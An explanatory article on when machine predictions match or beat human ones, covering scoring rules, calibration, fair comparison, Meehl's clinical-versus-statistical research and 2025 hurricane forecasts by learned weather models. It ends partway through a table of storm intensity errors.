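# When machine predictions match or beat human ones, and what follows from their speed

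## What does it mean to predict better than a person?

A predictive model is a mathematical procedure that takes the known facts of a case and returns a value or a probability for something unknown, such as tomorrow's rainfall, whether a patient will have a stroke, or who will win an election. People have always made such predictions by judgment. Computer models that learn from data now rival people in weather forecasting, in parts of medicine and on some questions about world events, and they produce predictions in seconds and by the thousand. Whether a given model predicts better than a person depends on the measure, on who the person is, and on what information each had.

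A learned model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. To estimate the risk of heart disease, for example, developers start with a formula that gives some weight to age, blood pressure and other factors. They collect the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the formula's results are as close as possible to those outcomes. The weights then stay fixed, and the formula estimates the risk for new patients. A simple model of this type may have a dozen parameters and a large neural network billions, but both are fitted to past cases and then applied to new ones.

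A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data as readily as real ones, which statisticians call overfitting. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that, on new patients, an overfitted model usually overestimates risk for people at high risk and underestimates it for people at low risk. A model's score is therefore of little use as evidence unless it comes from cases outside the training data.

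The word "prediction" covers two different jobs. A hurricane forecaster predicts an event that has not happened yet. A radiologist reading a scan predicts whether a tumour is already there, and a biopsy could settle the question within days. A forecast may take years to check, and chance can affect the outcome in the meantime. *Population Specific and Up to Date Cardiovascular Risk Charts* concludes from this difference that diagnosis is mainly about sorting people into the right groups, while for future events it is very important to get the probability itself right.

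### Keeping score

The most common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the average of (p − y)² over all the questions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

The squaring has a useful property. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

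q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only when the forecast p equals the true probability q, so nobody gains on average by moving away from an honest estimate. The term q(1 − q) comes from the chance in the event itself, so the forecast doesn't affect it. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, doesn't penalize exaggeration in this way, because it counts forecasts of 51% and 99% the same.

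A good Brier score depends on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

A clinic might treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who score above that threshold, and specificity is the share of people without it who score below. Lowering the threshold flags more people both with and without the disease, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease received a higher score than a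 randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A small invented example shows how calibration and discrimination come apart. Ana and Ben answer the same five questions.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | No | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | No | 50% | 70% |
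| 5 | No | 0% | 70% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated on this tiny set. Two of the four events she put at 50% happened, and the one she put at 0% did not. Ben is badly calibrated, since his forecasts average 80% but only 40% of the events happened. His ranking is perfect, though, because in all six pairs of an event that happened and one that did not, he gave the higher figure to the one that happened, for an AUC of 1. Ana got two of the pairs right and tied on four, for an AUC of 0.67. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. Ben's are both perfect at a threshold of 85%, but at 60% he flags every event and his specificity is zero.

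On the Brier score Ana wins, 0.20 to 0.328. But anyone who noticed Ben's habit and took 40 points off each of his figures would score 0.168 and beat her. Miscalibration of this sort is repairable, given enough past cases to measure it. Weak discrimination is harder to mend, since no relabelling of Ana's four 50s could separate the events that happened from the ones that did not. (Five questions could not establish any of this in practice. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without.)

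A forecaster can even be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because one of the five candidates she gave 10% won, a rate of 20%. But her forecast is plainly more useful, and in this case her Brier score is also better, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

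The opposite mistake is to trust a model that ranks people well but gives bad probabilities, and in medicine it can lead to overtreatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, so a reader who looked only at the AUC would have picked it, but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

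An error or a Brier score means little until there is something to hold it against. The usual yardstick is a baseline, a simple reference prediction that any serious forecaster should beat, such as the historical average or, for some world events, a market price. Skill is the percentage by which the forecast improves on it:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

If 40% of questions like Ana's and Ben's had come out "yes" in the past, someone who answered 40% every time would have scored 0.24. Against that baseline, Ana has a skill of 17% and Ben has a skill of −37%. The US National Hurricane Center scores its storm-track forecasts in the same way. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) puts their skill two days ahead at 72% for the 2025 Atlantic season. The forecasts missed by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, compared with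 190.6 for a statistical baseline that does not use the current state of the atmosphere. Almost anyone looks skilful against an easy baseline, so reports of skill should state the baseline used.

### What makes a comparison fair

People and machines have to be compared on the same cases. Comparing averages from different sets of questions can give badly wrong results, because the mix of questions can decide the ranking. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but improves on the coin tosses, from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a lower, and so better, score of about 0.1. The Hurricane Center's average miss falls from 53.4 nautical miles across all 148 of its forecasts to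 49.2 across the 135 for which the rival models also had an entry.

The person and the machine also need the same information, or at least a clear account of the difference. A doctor who can examine the patient has a different task from a model that reads typed notes. In other comparisons, the AI system may have more information than the person. Many test questions come from websites where people have already posted forecasts, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) may have seen those forecasts in its training data or can find them by searching. A claim that the model "matches" the human crowd is then circular, since the model could have copied the crowd. They propose openly showing the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

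Deadlines matter because a later forecast can be based on newer information. When verifiers compare storm forecasts, they exclude any model run that finishes after the official forecast goes out and use an adjusted version of the previous run instead.

"Human performance" can mean the score of one expert, who may have had a bad day or be unusually good. It can also mean the average of many experts' scores, or the score of a group's median prediction. The median is usually harder to beat than the average expert because individual errors partly cancel when predictions are combined. Suppose that three people give an event probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. Their median prediction, 60%, scores better, at 0.16. This is usual for the median, but only the mean prediction is guaranteed to score at least as well as the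 members do on average. A model could therefore beat the average expert and lose to the same experts' combined prediction. Comparing the model with an expert who has tools, such as a search engine, a risk calculator or the model's own output, is a different test again.

The choice of comparison group can change the result. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled studies of generative AI in medical diagnosis, 17 of which compared the models with physicians. Non-expert physicians were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the models, a negligible gap, while expert physicians were 15.8 points more accurate. The studies date from before July 2024 and mostly concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the choice of comparison group still matters.

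Reporting standards have begun to ask for details about the human result. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives full marks on human performance only if the developers state the figure and explain how they obtained it. Its criterion also asks whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on the chemical and biological capabilities of AI models, also asks for the statistical uncertainty of the human result and any important differences between the tests given to people and to the model.

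### No significant difference

Comparisons of people and machines often find "no significant difference". This may mean that the two predict equally well, or that the study was too small to tell them apart. A significance test assumes that there is no difference and measures how surprising the data would then be. The more surprising the data, the lower the p-value. A high p-value therefore does not show that the two are equally good, though readers often take it that way. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers make this mistake and present a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

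A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large, as the figures of Takita and colleagues show. Physicians as a whole, experts included, outperformed the models by a pooled 9.9 points, with a p-value of 0.10, which is "not significant" by the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps compatible with the data, ran from 2.3 points in the models' favour to 22.0 in the physicians'. For non-experts alone, the gap was only 0.6 points, but the interval ran from 14.5 points in the models' favour to 15.7 in the physicians'. A difference of 15 points in either direction would matter a great deal to a hospital. Such a result is best called parity, meaning that we cannot tell from the available data which predictor is better, and it is easiest to reach when data are scarce.

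Showing that two things are nearly equal takes a different test, and someone must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Halsey's example uses hypothetical heart rates of red deer while walking and while rutting, and treats a gap of under 10 beats a minute as meaningless. An ordinary test gives p = 0.245, which does not show whether the rates differ. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap of more than 10 beats in either direction. They do (p = 0.003 for one direction and p = 0.01 for the other), so the true gap is very probably too small to matter. If the second p-value had been 0.437, more data would have been needed to reach a conclusion.

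Often the comparison only needs to show that a model is not too much worse than a person. If a model is cheaper or faster than a specialist, its users may accept a small loss of accuracy and would hardly object to a gain. Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials for this purpose. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain such a trial as a test of whether a new treatment is "not unacceptably worse" than the old one. The investigators fix a margin, Δ, in advance, then compute the confidence interval for the new treatment's result minus the old one's. They declare non-inferiority if the whole interval lies above −Δ. If it also lies above zero, the new treatment is superior. In the earlier comparison with non-expert physicians, the interval for models minus physicians runs from −15.7 to 14.5 points. With a margin of 5 points, chosen for illustration, the models fail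 the test because the interval extends far below −5, even though the measured gap is less than one point.

A treatment can pass a non-inferiority test and still be demonstrably worse, as happens with a margin of 3 and an interval from −2.7 to −1.5. The value of a non-inferiority claim therefore depends on the margin. Schumi and Wittes also warn that careless work helps a product to pass. If a trial accidentally mixes its two groups of patients, for example, the groups will look alike. Comparisons between people and models can have a similar problem, because random errors in the recorded outcomes tend to shrink the gap in accuracy between a good predictor and a poor one.

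*Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) points out that most noninferiority trials of drugs have no untreated group, so it can be hard to know whether the new treatment is better than no treatment. For predictions, the equivalent of the untreated group is a baseline such as the historical average. A model may well be non-inferior to experts who do no better than that average, and a comparison that left the average out wouldn't show this.

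### Leakage and distribution shift

Even a comparison with the right cases and the right people can mislead if information about the outcome reaches the model before it predicts. This is called leakage, and it inflates the model's measured accuracy. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* demonstrates it deliberately. The study modelled which children had leg or foot pain, and left in a variable that recorded where the pain was, with "no pain" as one of its possible values. The AUC was exactly 1.000, when the same data could support about 0.96 at best. The paper cites a count by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Language models have their own form of leakage, which *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls temporal knowledge leakage. A model asked to predict a past event may instead recall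 the outcome from its training text.

Even a score free of leakage may not hold for new users, because the cases on which people use a model can differ from those it learned from. This difference is called distribution shift. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for narrowed heart arteries in patients with chest pain, developed on 5,677 people at 18 European and American centres. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme at both ends. The disease was more common in Innsbruck than in the original data (44% against 31%), so comparing only the two rates would have suggested predicted risks that were too low. Re-estimating the model's parameters on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration, but that required several thousand local patients with known diagnoses.

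## Why do simple formulas often beat experts?

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before computers could learn from data. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about forecasts of human behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or what grades a student will get. Meehl called it clinical prediction when an expert weighs the facts about a person in their head, even if the expert is a teacher or a parole officer, and statistical prediction when a formula combines the facts by a fixed rule based on past cases. He concluded that, given the same facts, the formula would do at least as well as the expert. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited this claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and thought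 clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones.

Meehl had about 20 studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reported that the formula equalled or beat the experts in every one. Some of the formulas were very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. His count predicted failure on parole at least as well as the prison psychiatrists did. It also gave a prediction for every man, including the many whose cases the psychiatrists left undecided.

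In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They had each student's aptitude score and school record, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. Sarbin's equation used only the aptitude score and the school record. It predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better, explaining 8 percentage points more of the variation among the men.

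### How often the expert wins

Meehl's book led to many more comparisons, and three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) have since summarized them. The broadest, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour, from medical diagnosis to success in military training. "Mechanical" means made by a fixed rule, whether or not the rule was fitted to data. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than the experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts' were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

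In one of these analyses, Grove and Meehl took the median difference in accuracy within each study and counted it as a win if it was at least about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and the other 64 were close. They looked for a field or profession in which experts reliably did better and found none. The experts' training and experience also made little difference. The cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, as they admit, and a small study can land on either side of it by chance. But chance would not produce 64 wins against 8 if the two methods were equally good.

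*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) focused on mental health practitioners. It covered 67 studies from 56 years of research, which gave 92 effect sizes (measures of the difference between statistical and clinical prediction). In the 48 comparisons that met its strictest standards, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht reports that 52% of those comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

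In the third meta-analysis, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. They measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. They lowered the formulas' correlations to allow for overfitting. Their strictest correction estimates how well a formula fitted to one group of people would predict outcomes for a new group.

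| Outcome | Formula | Formula, strictest correction | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher than the experts', but the strictest correction removes the formula's advantage for two of the five outcomes. Before any correction, the experts did better in only one of the 25 samples, a 1964 study of 38 students in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement and the formula correlated 0.54. With so few students, that result could easily be luck.

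### Why judgment loses accuracy

A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, but people often don't. Someone reading a hundred applications may weigh the interview heavily for one applicant and the test score heavily for the next. If these shifts are unrelated to how the applicants turn out, they add random error to the predictions.

Inconsistency worsens a judge's Brier score. Suppose that 30% of the applicants with a certain set of test scores and grades go on to succeed. A formula that gives each of them a 30% chance of success scores 0.21. A judge gives 10% to half of them and 50% to the other half, with no relation to who succeeds. Her forecasts average 30%, so she is right about the group as a whole, but she scores 0.25. She could have got the same score by answering 50% for everyone.

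Recht argues that if all we know about two people is the same set of recorded facts, and we judge forecasts by their average score, the best policy is to give both people the same forecast. That forecast depends only on how often the event happens among people with those facts. He concludes that statistical rules are therefore more accurate "almost by definition". The argument assumes that the future resembles the past and that the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded facts. It also describes the best possible rule, while a real formula has to estimate its weights from a limited number of cases.

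A fitted formula weights each fact, or cue, by its relation to the outcome in past cases. People choose their weights from memory and impressions, and Kuncel and colleagues suggest that people give too much attention to the cues that stand out. A formula is also easier to correct. Its weights are written down, so its developers can compare its predictions with the outcomes and refit it. A manager may learn after two years that a new employee has done badly, but by then she probably can't say how much the interview influenced her.

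In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a way to separate a judge's inconsistency from her choice of weights. A researcher asks the judge to rate many cases, then fits an equation that predicts her ratings from the cues. This "model of the judge" contains her usual weights without her inconsistency, and it uses no information about outcomes. If the judge's departures from her usual weights were mostly insight, replacing her with the equation would make the predictions worse. According to Kuncel and colleagues, studies consistently find that the equation outperforms the judge it was based on.

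The mathematics comes from the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured a judge looking at the outcome through a lens made of cues. It uses two equations, one that predicts the outcome from the cues and one that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome is then

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the best equation's predictions, so it measures how well these cues predict the outcome. Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the predictions of the model of the judge, so it measures her consistency. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and is 1 if her usual weights are ideal. C is the correlation between her departures from her usual weights and the best equation's errors, so it measures insight that the equations miss.

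If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is G·Rₑ·Rₛ and her model's is G·Rₑ, so the model is more accurate whenever she is at all inconsistent (Rₛ below 1).

### Three cues and an inconsistent judge

Suppose a college predicts its students' success from a test score, school grades and an interview rating. The three are unrelated to one another, and each is on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1. In past records, the best weights are 2 for the test, 2 for grades and 1 for the interview, and the resulting score has a correlation of 0.60 with success.

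An admissions officer likes interviews. Her usual weights are 1 for the test, 2 for grades and 2 for the interview. She is inconsistent, so each of her ratings contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2.25 points, compared with 3 points for the consistent part. Rₛ is therefore 0.8. G is 8/9, and we assume for now that C is zero.

| Method | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Best weights (2, 2, 1) | 0.60 |
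| Equal weights (1, 1, 1) | 0.58 |
| Model of the officer (1, 2, 2) | 0.53 |
| Average of four such officers | 0.50 |
| One officer | 0.43 |

Her poor weights lower her accuracy by 0.07, from 0.60 to 0.53, and her inconsistency lowers it by about another 0.10. Averaging four officers who have the same weights but independent errors recovers most of the loss from inconsistency but none of the loss from poor weights. Kuncel and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several raters when an organization won't give up expert judgment.

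The effect on individual applicants can be large. Suppose Carla is one point above average on the test and in grades and average in the interview, while Dan is one point above average in the interview and average on the other two. The best formula puts Carla ahead by 4 points to 1, and the officer's own weights put her ahead by 3 to 2. But if the random errors follow a bell curve, the officer will rank Dan first about 38% of the time.

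Insight could make up for this if C were high enough. In the example, the officer would need a C of about 0.22 to match the model of herself and about 0.36 to match the best formula. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which C was typically zero or very small.

Equal weights do nearly as well as the best weights in the table, although they ignore the past records. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that this is common. A weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat wrong, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. Real cues also tend to overlap, which brings the results of different weightings even closer together. For example, students with high test scores usually have good grades. Nobody has to estimate equal weights, which helps when there are few past cases. The Apgar score for newborn babies weights its cues equally,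 adding up 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour.

Where good data exist, fitted weights are still better than equal weights. Grove and Meehl found that fitted linear formulas did best against the experts and that simple unweighted sums did less well.

### The broken leg

Clinicians, like formulas, rely on past cases, and usually on fewer of them. An old objection to formulas is that every person is unique, so group frequencies can't be used to predict what an individual will do. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that a particular delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, whatever the percentage among similar delinquents. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied ten years later that if patients had nothing in common, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too. Allport may be right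 that complete knowledge of a person's life would allow a perfect forecast, but no forecaster has that knowledge.

Meehl himself gave a harder case, in which Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A formula with no entry for broken legs will still give a 90% chance that he goes this Friday, while anyone who knows about the injury will put the chance near zero.

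Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice facts of this kind, but he replied that we should check how often they are right when they act on them. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert reverses 50 of them because she thinks she has seen a broken leg. Ten of the 50 are real exceptions, so she corrects ten errors. The other 40 are ordinary cases, and the formula was right about 36 of them. Reversing these 40 adds 36 errors and corrects 4. The total number of correct predictions falls from 900 to 878. Reversing yes-or-no predictions improves the total only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases reversed.

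A broken leg is an unusually clear exception because it almost settles the question and everyone agrees on what it means. A prisoner's attitude in an interview is much harder to interpret. The experts in Grove's studies were free to act on any exception they noticed, so the results already include any accuracy they gained by doing so. Once people know a fact is decisive, they can also add it to the formula.

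The reply is weaker when some errors are far more serious than others. A simple count gives a missed drug allergy the same weight as any other mistake. If one missed allergy does more harm than many false alarms, doctors should act on a suspicion even when most suspicions turn out to be wrong. The comparison should weight errors by the harm they do, which most published tallies don't.

Kuncel and colleagues found no evidence in the research on hiring for a related objection, that a formula will go out of date as jobs change while an expert adapts. If this did happen, they would put the expert's new weights into the formula and still use it to add up the scores.

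### What experts know

Having more information can't explain the formulas' wins in these studies. Grove and Meehl excluded any study in which each side had facts that the other lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the experts had everything the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. The experts' extra information may explain some of their eight wins and some of the 64 close results.

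More information doesn't always help experts, either. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview. In the worked example, the officer's fondness for interviews had the same effect.

Some doctors object that the most important knowledge never gets recorded in a patient's file. Luchins, in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, argues that medicine depends on implicit knowledge, which doctors gain through years of practice and can't reduce to explicit rules. He also cites research on simple rules of thumb as evidence that statistical techniques are not necessarily superior. When a forecast has a definite outcome, implicit knowledge should make the doctor's forecast more accurate than a formula's, even if the doctor can't explain why, but in most of the studies it did not. The objection is stronger for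 the large part of a doctor's work that these studies leave out, such as deciding what to ask and noticing that something is wrong.

Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, accept much of this and still prefer the formula. They argue that clinicians supply information that frequency tables lack, and that a mechanical rule should combine it. In their first study, models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against statistical regressions. In the second, overall judgments were less accurate than a mechanical combination of smaller judgments.

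Phyllis Wittman had used the same division of labour in a 1941 study. Her scale used 30 ratings of patients' history and psychiatric examination to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the ratings were subjective impressions, and Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on earlier research. Grove and Meehl report that the scale correctly identified 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission and 85% of the 139 who did not improve. The psychiatric staff, predicting in conference, identified 52% and 49%. Staff also judged the outcomes, which probably raised their score.

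## Do learned weather models beat human forecasters?

Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence on whether machines predict better than people, because outcomes are known within days and the US National Hurricane Center publishes its forecasters' errors every year alongside those of the models. In 2025, a learned model from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of tropical storms more accurately than the Center's official forecasts at most lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made). On storm strength, the forecasters were about as accurate as the model in the Atlantic and more accurate in the eastern Pacific. However, the forecasters could see the model's output when making their own predictions.

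### How a learned weather model works

A conventional weather model starts from an estimate of the current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at points all over the globe. A supercomputer solves the equations of physics to work out what these values will be a few minutes later, then repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. Two of the best-known conventional models are the Global Forecast System (GFS) of the US weather agency NOAA and the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

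A learned model uses a neural network instead of physics equations. To train it, developers need a complete record of past weather, which observations alone can't provide because weather stations, balloons and satellites have never covered the whole atmosphere. Meteorologists fill the gaps with a reanalysis, in which they run a physics model through past decades and regularly correct it with observations from the time. Most current AI models train on reanalysis data, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026).

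In training, the network receives the weather at one moment from the reanalysis and predicts the weather a few hours later. Training fits the network's parameters to several decades of such examples.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, predicts the weather six hours ahead from the two most recent states of the atmosphere. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own prediction as input and predicts the next six hours. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps, and an error in an early step carries over into the later ones.

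GraphCast gives one forecast for each starting state. DeepMind's later model GenCast can give many, because each of its steps begins with random noise that the network refines into a plausible state of the atmosphere. Fifty runs make an ensemble, and if a storm reaches Florida in 20 of them, a forecaster can put the chance of that at about 40%.

Both models start from an estimate of the current weather. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, note that most learned models still get this estimate from data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short physics forecast. Physics models therefore supply the starting state and, through the reanalysis, much of the training data. A few new models forecast directly from observations.

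### The systems in operation

ECMWF launched an ensemble version of its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, in July 2025. NOAA put three systems into operation that December. AIGFS makes a single forecast, AIGEFS makes an ensemble, and HGEFS combines the AI ensemble with NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS.

AIGFS completes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with roughly 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based GFS needs, according to Particle.news' *NOAA Deploys AI Weather Models, Including First Hybrid Ensemble*. The computing used for one GFS forecast could therefore produce about 330 AIGFS forecasts. The AI ensemble needs about 9% of the computing that GEFS does. These figures are for running a finished model and do not appear to include training, which takes far more computing than a single forecast but happens only once for each version.

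insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) gives the early results on accuracy. The AI ensemble extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours compared with GEFS, so that a six-day forecast would be about as good as a five-day forecast had been. The hybrid, with 62 forecasts in its pool, consistently outperformed both the AI ensemble and the physics ensemble.

It may seem odd that adding a weaker ensemble to a stronger one improves it. Hogsett's explanation is that the two types of model work differently and so make different errors. Suppose that two forecasts have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their average then has variance

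σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

If the errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), averaging does not reduce them. At ρ = 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter and the typical error by about 13%. Averaging can still help when one forecast is somewhat worse than the other, as long as their errors differ enough. The hybrid's results therefore suggest that the physics models contain information that the learned ones lack, though some of the gain may come from pooling more forecasts. NOAA ran the tests itself, and they covered only an initial period.

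### Why an accurate model can arrive too late

The Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each active storm every six hours. The forecast based on conditions at 12:00 Universal Time goes out at 15:00. The GFS run that starts from the same conditions finishes at about 16:00, too late for forecasters to use it in that forecast.

The Center calls such a run "late" guidance and uses an adjusted older run in its place. For the noon forecast, it takes the GFS run from 06:00, which includes a predicted position for noon. If that position is 20 miles too far north, the Center shifts the rest of the predicted track so that it starts at the storm's observed position. It corrects the predicted strength in the same way. The result counts as "early" guidance because forecasters have it in time, and the Center scores its own forecasts against early guidance only. If the 06:00 run is missing, the Center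 can use a run up to 12 hours old.

The adjustment corrects the starting point but can't add information gathered since 06:00 about the winds that will steer the storm. A model that runs in minutes is more likely to meet the deadline with current data, but it can still be late because it can't run until its starting state is ready.

### Storm tracks in 2025

The Center measures track error as the distance between the storm centre's predicted position and its position in the "best track", a smoothed history of the storm that experts prepare afterwards from all the available data. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, each with positions for eight lead times. The average error rose from 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours to 162 nautical miles (300 km) at 120 hours. It was smaller than the average for the previous five years at every lead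 time.

A forecast counts only if the storm still existed at the time being forecast. There were 215 such forecasts at 12 hours but only 64 at 120 hours, so the five-day figures rest on much less evidence. The comparison with DeepMind's model has somewhat fewer cases because it includes only forecasts for which every model had an entry. DeepMind's entry is the average of its ensemble.

| Average track error (nautical miles) | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
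|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model's errors were slightly smaller than the Center's at 12 hours and 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. For comparison, the Center's own 48-hour error in 2025 was 9% below its average for the previous five years. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the Center from 12 to 72 hours, but that description fits only the 12-hour result. At four and five days in the Atlantic, the two were nearly level. In the eastern Pacific, there was almost no difference on the first day, but the model led by 27% at four days.

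Only DeepMind's model beat the forecasters, who comfortably beat the conventional models. For 48-hour forecasts in the Atlantic, the average error was 65.2 nautical miles for ECMWF's physics model and 78.9 for the GFS. The forecasters also did slightly better than the best consensus aid, HCCA, a weighted average of several models with an average error of 52.5 nautical miles.

The comparison includes 135 Atlantic forecasts at 48 hours, from at most 11 named storms, because the model was not available for the first two of the season. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the effective sample is smaller than 135. The published averages also have no confidence intervals. The model was ahead at most lead times in two oceans, which makes luck a less likely explanation than if the results came from one season in one ocean.

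Hogsett says in the Q&A that the official forecast beats any individual model. This was true on average from 2023 to 2025 for the Center's Atlantic track forecasts, which were better than every individual model with a three-year record and about as skilful as the best consensus aids. DeepMind's model was not in that comparison because it first ran in 2025. The Center's own figures for that season's track forecasts conflict with Hogsett's claim.

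### Storm strength in 2025

A storm's intensity is its highest sustained wind speed, and the error is the difference in knots between the predicted and actual speeds (one knot is 1.85 km/h).

| Average intensity error (knots) | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 hours | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
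| 48 hours | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
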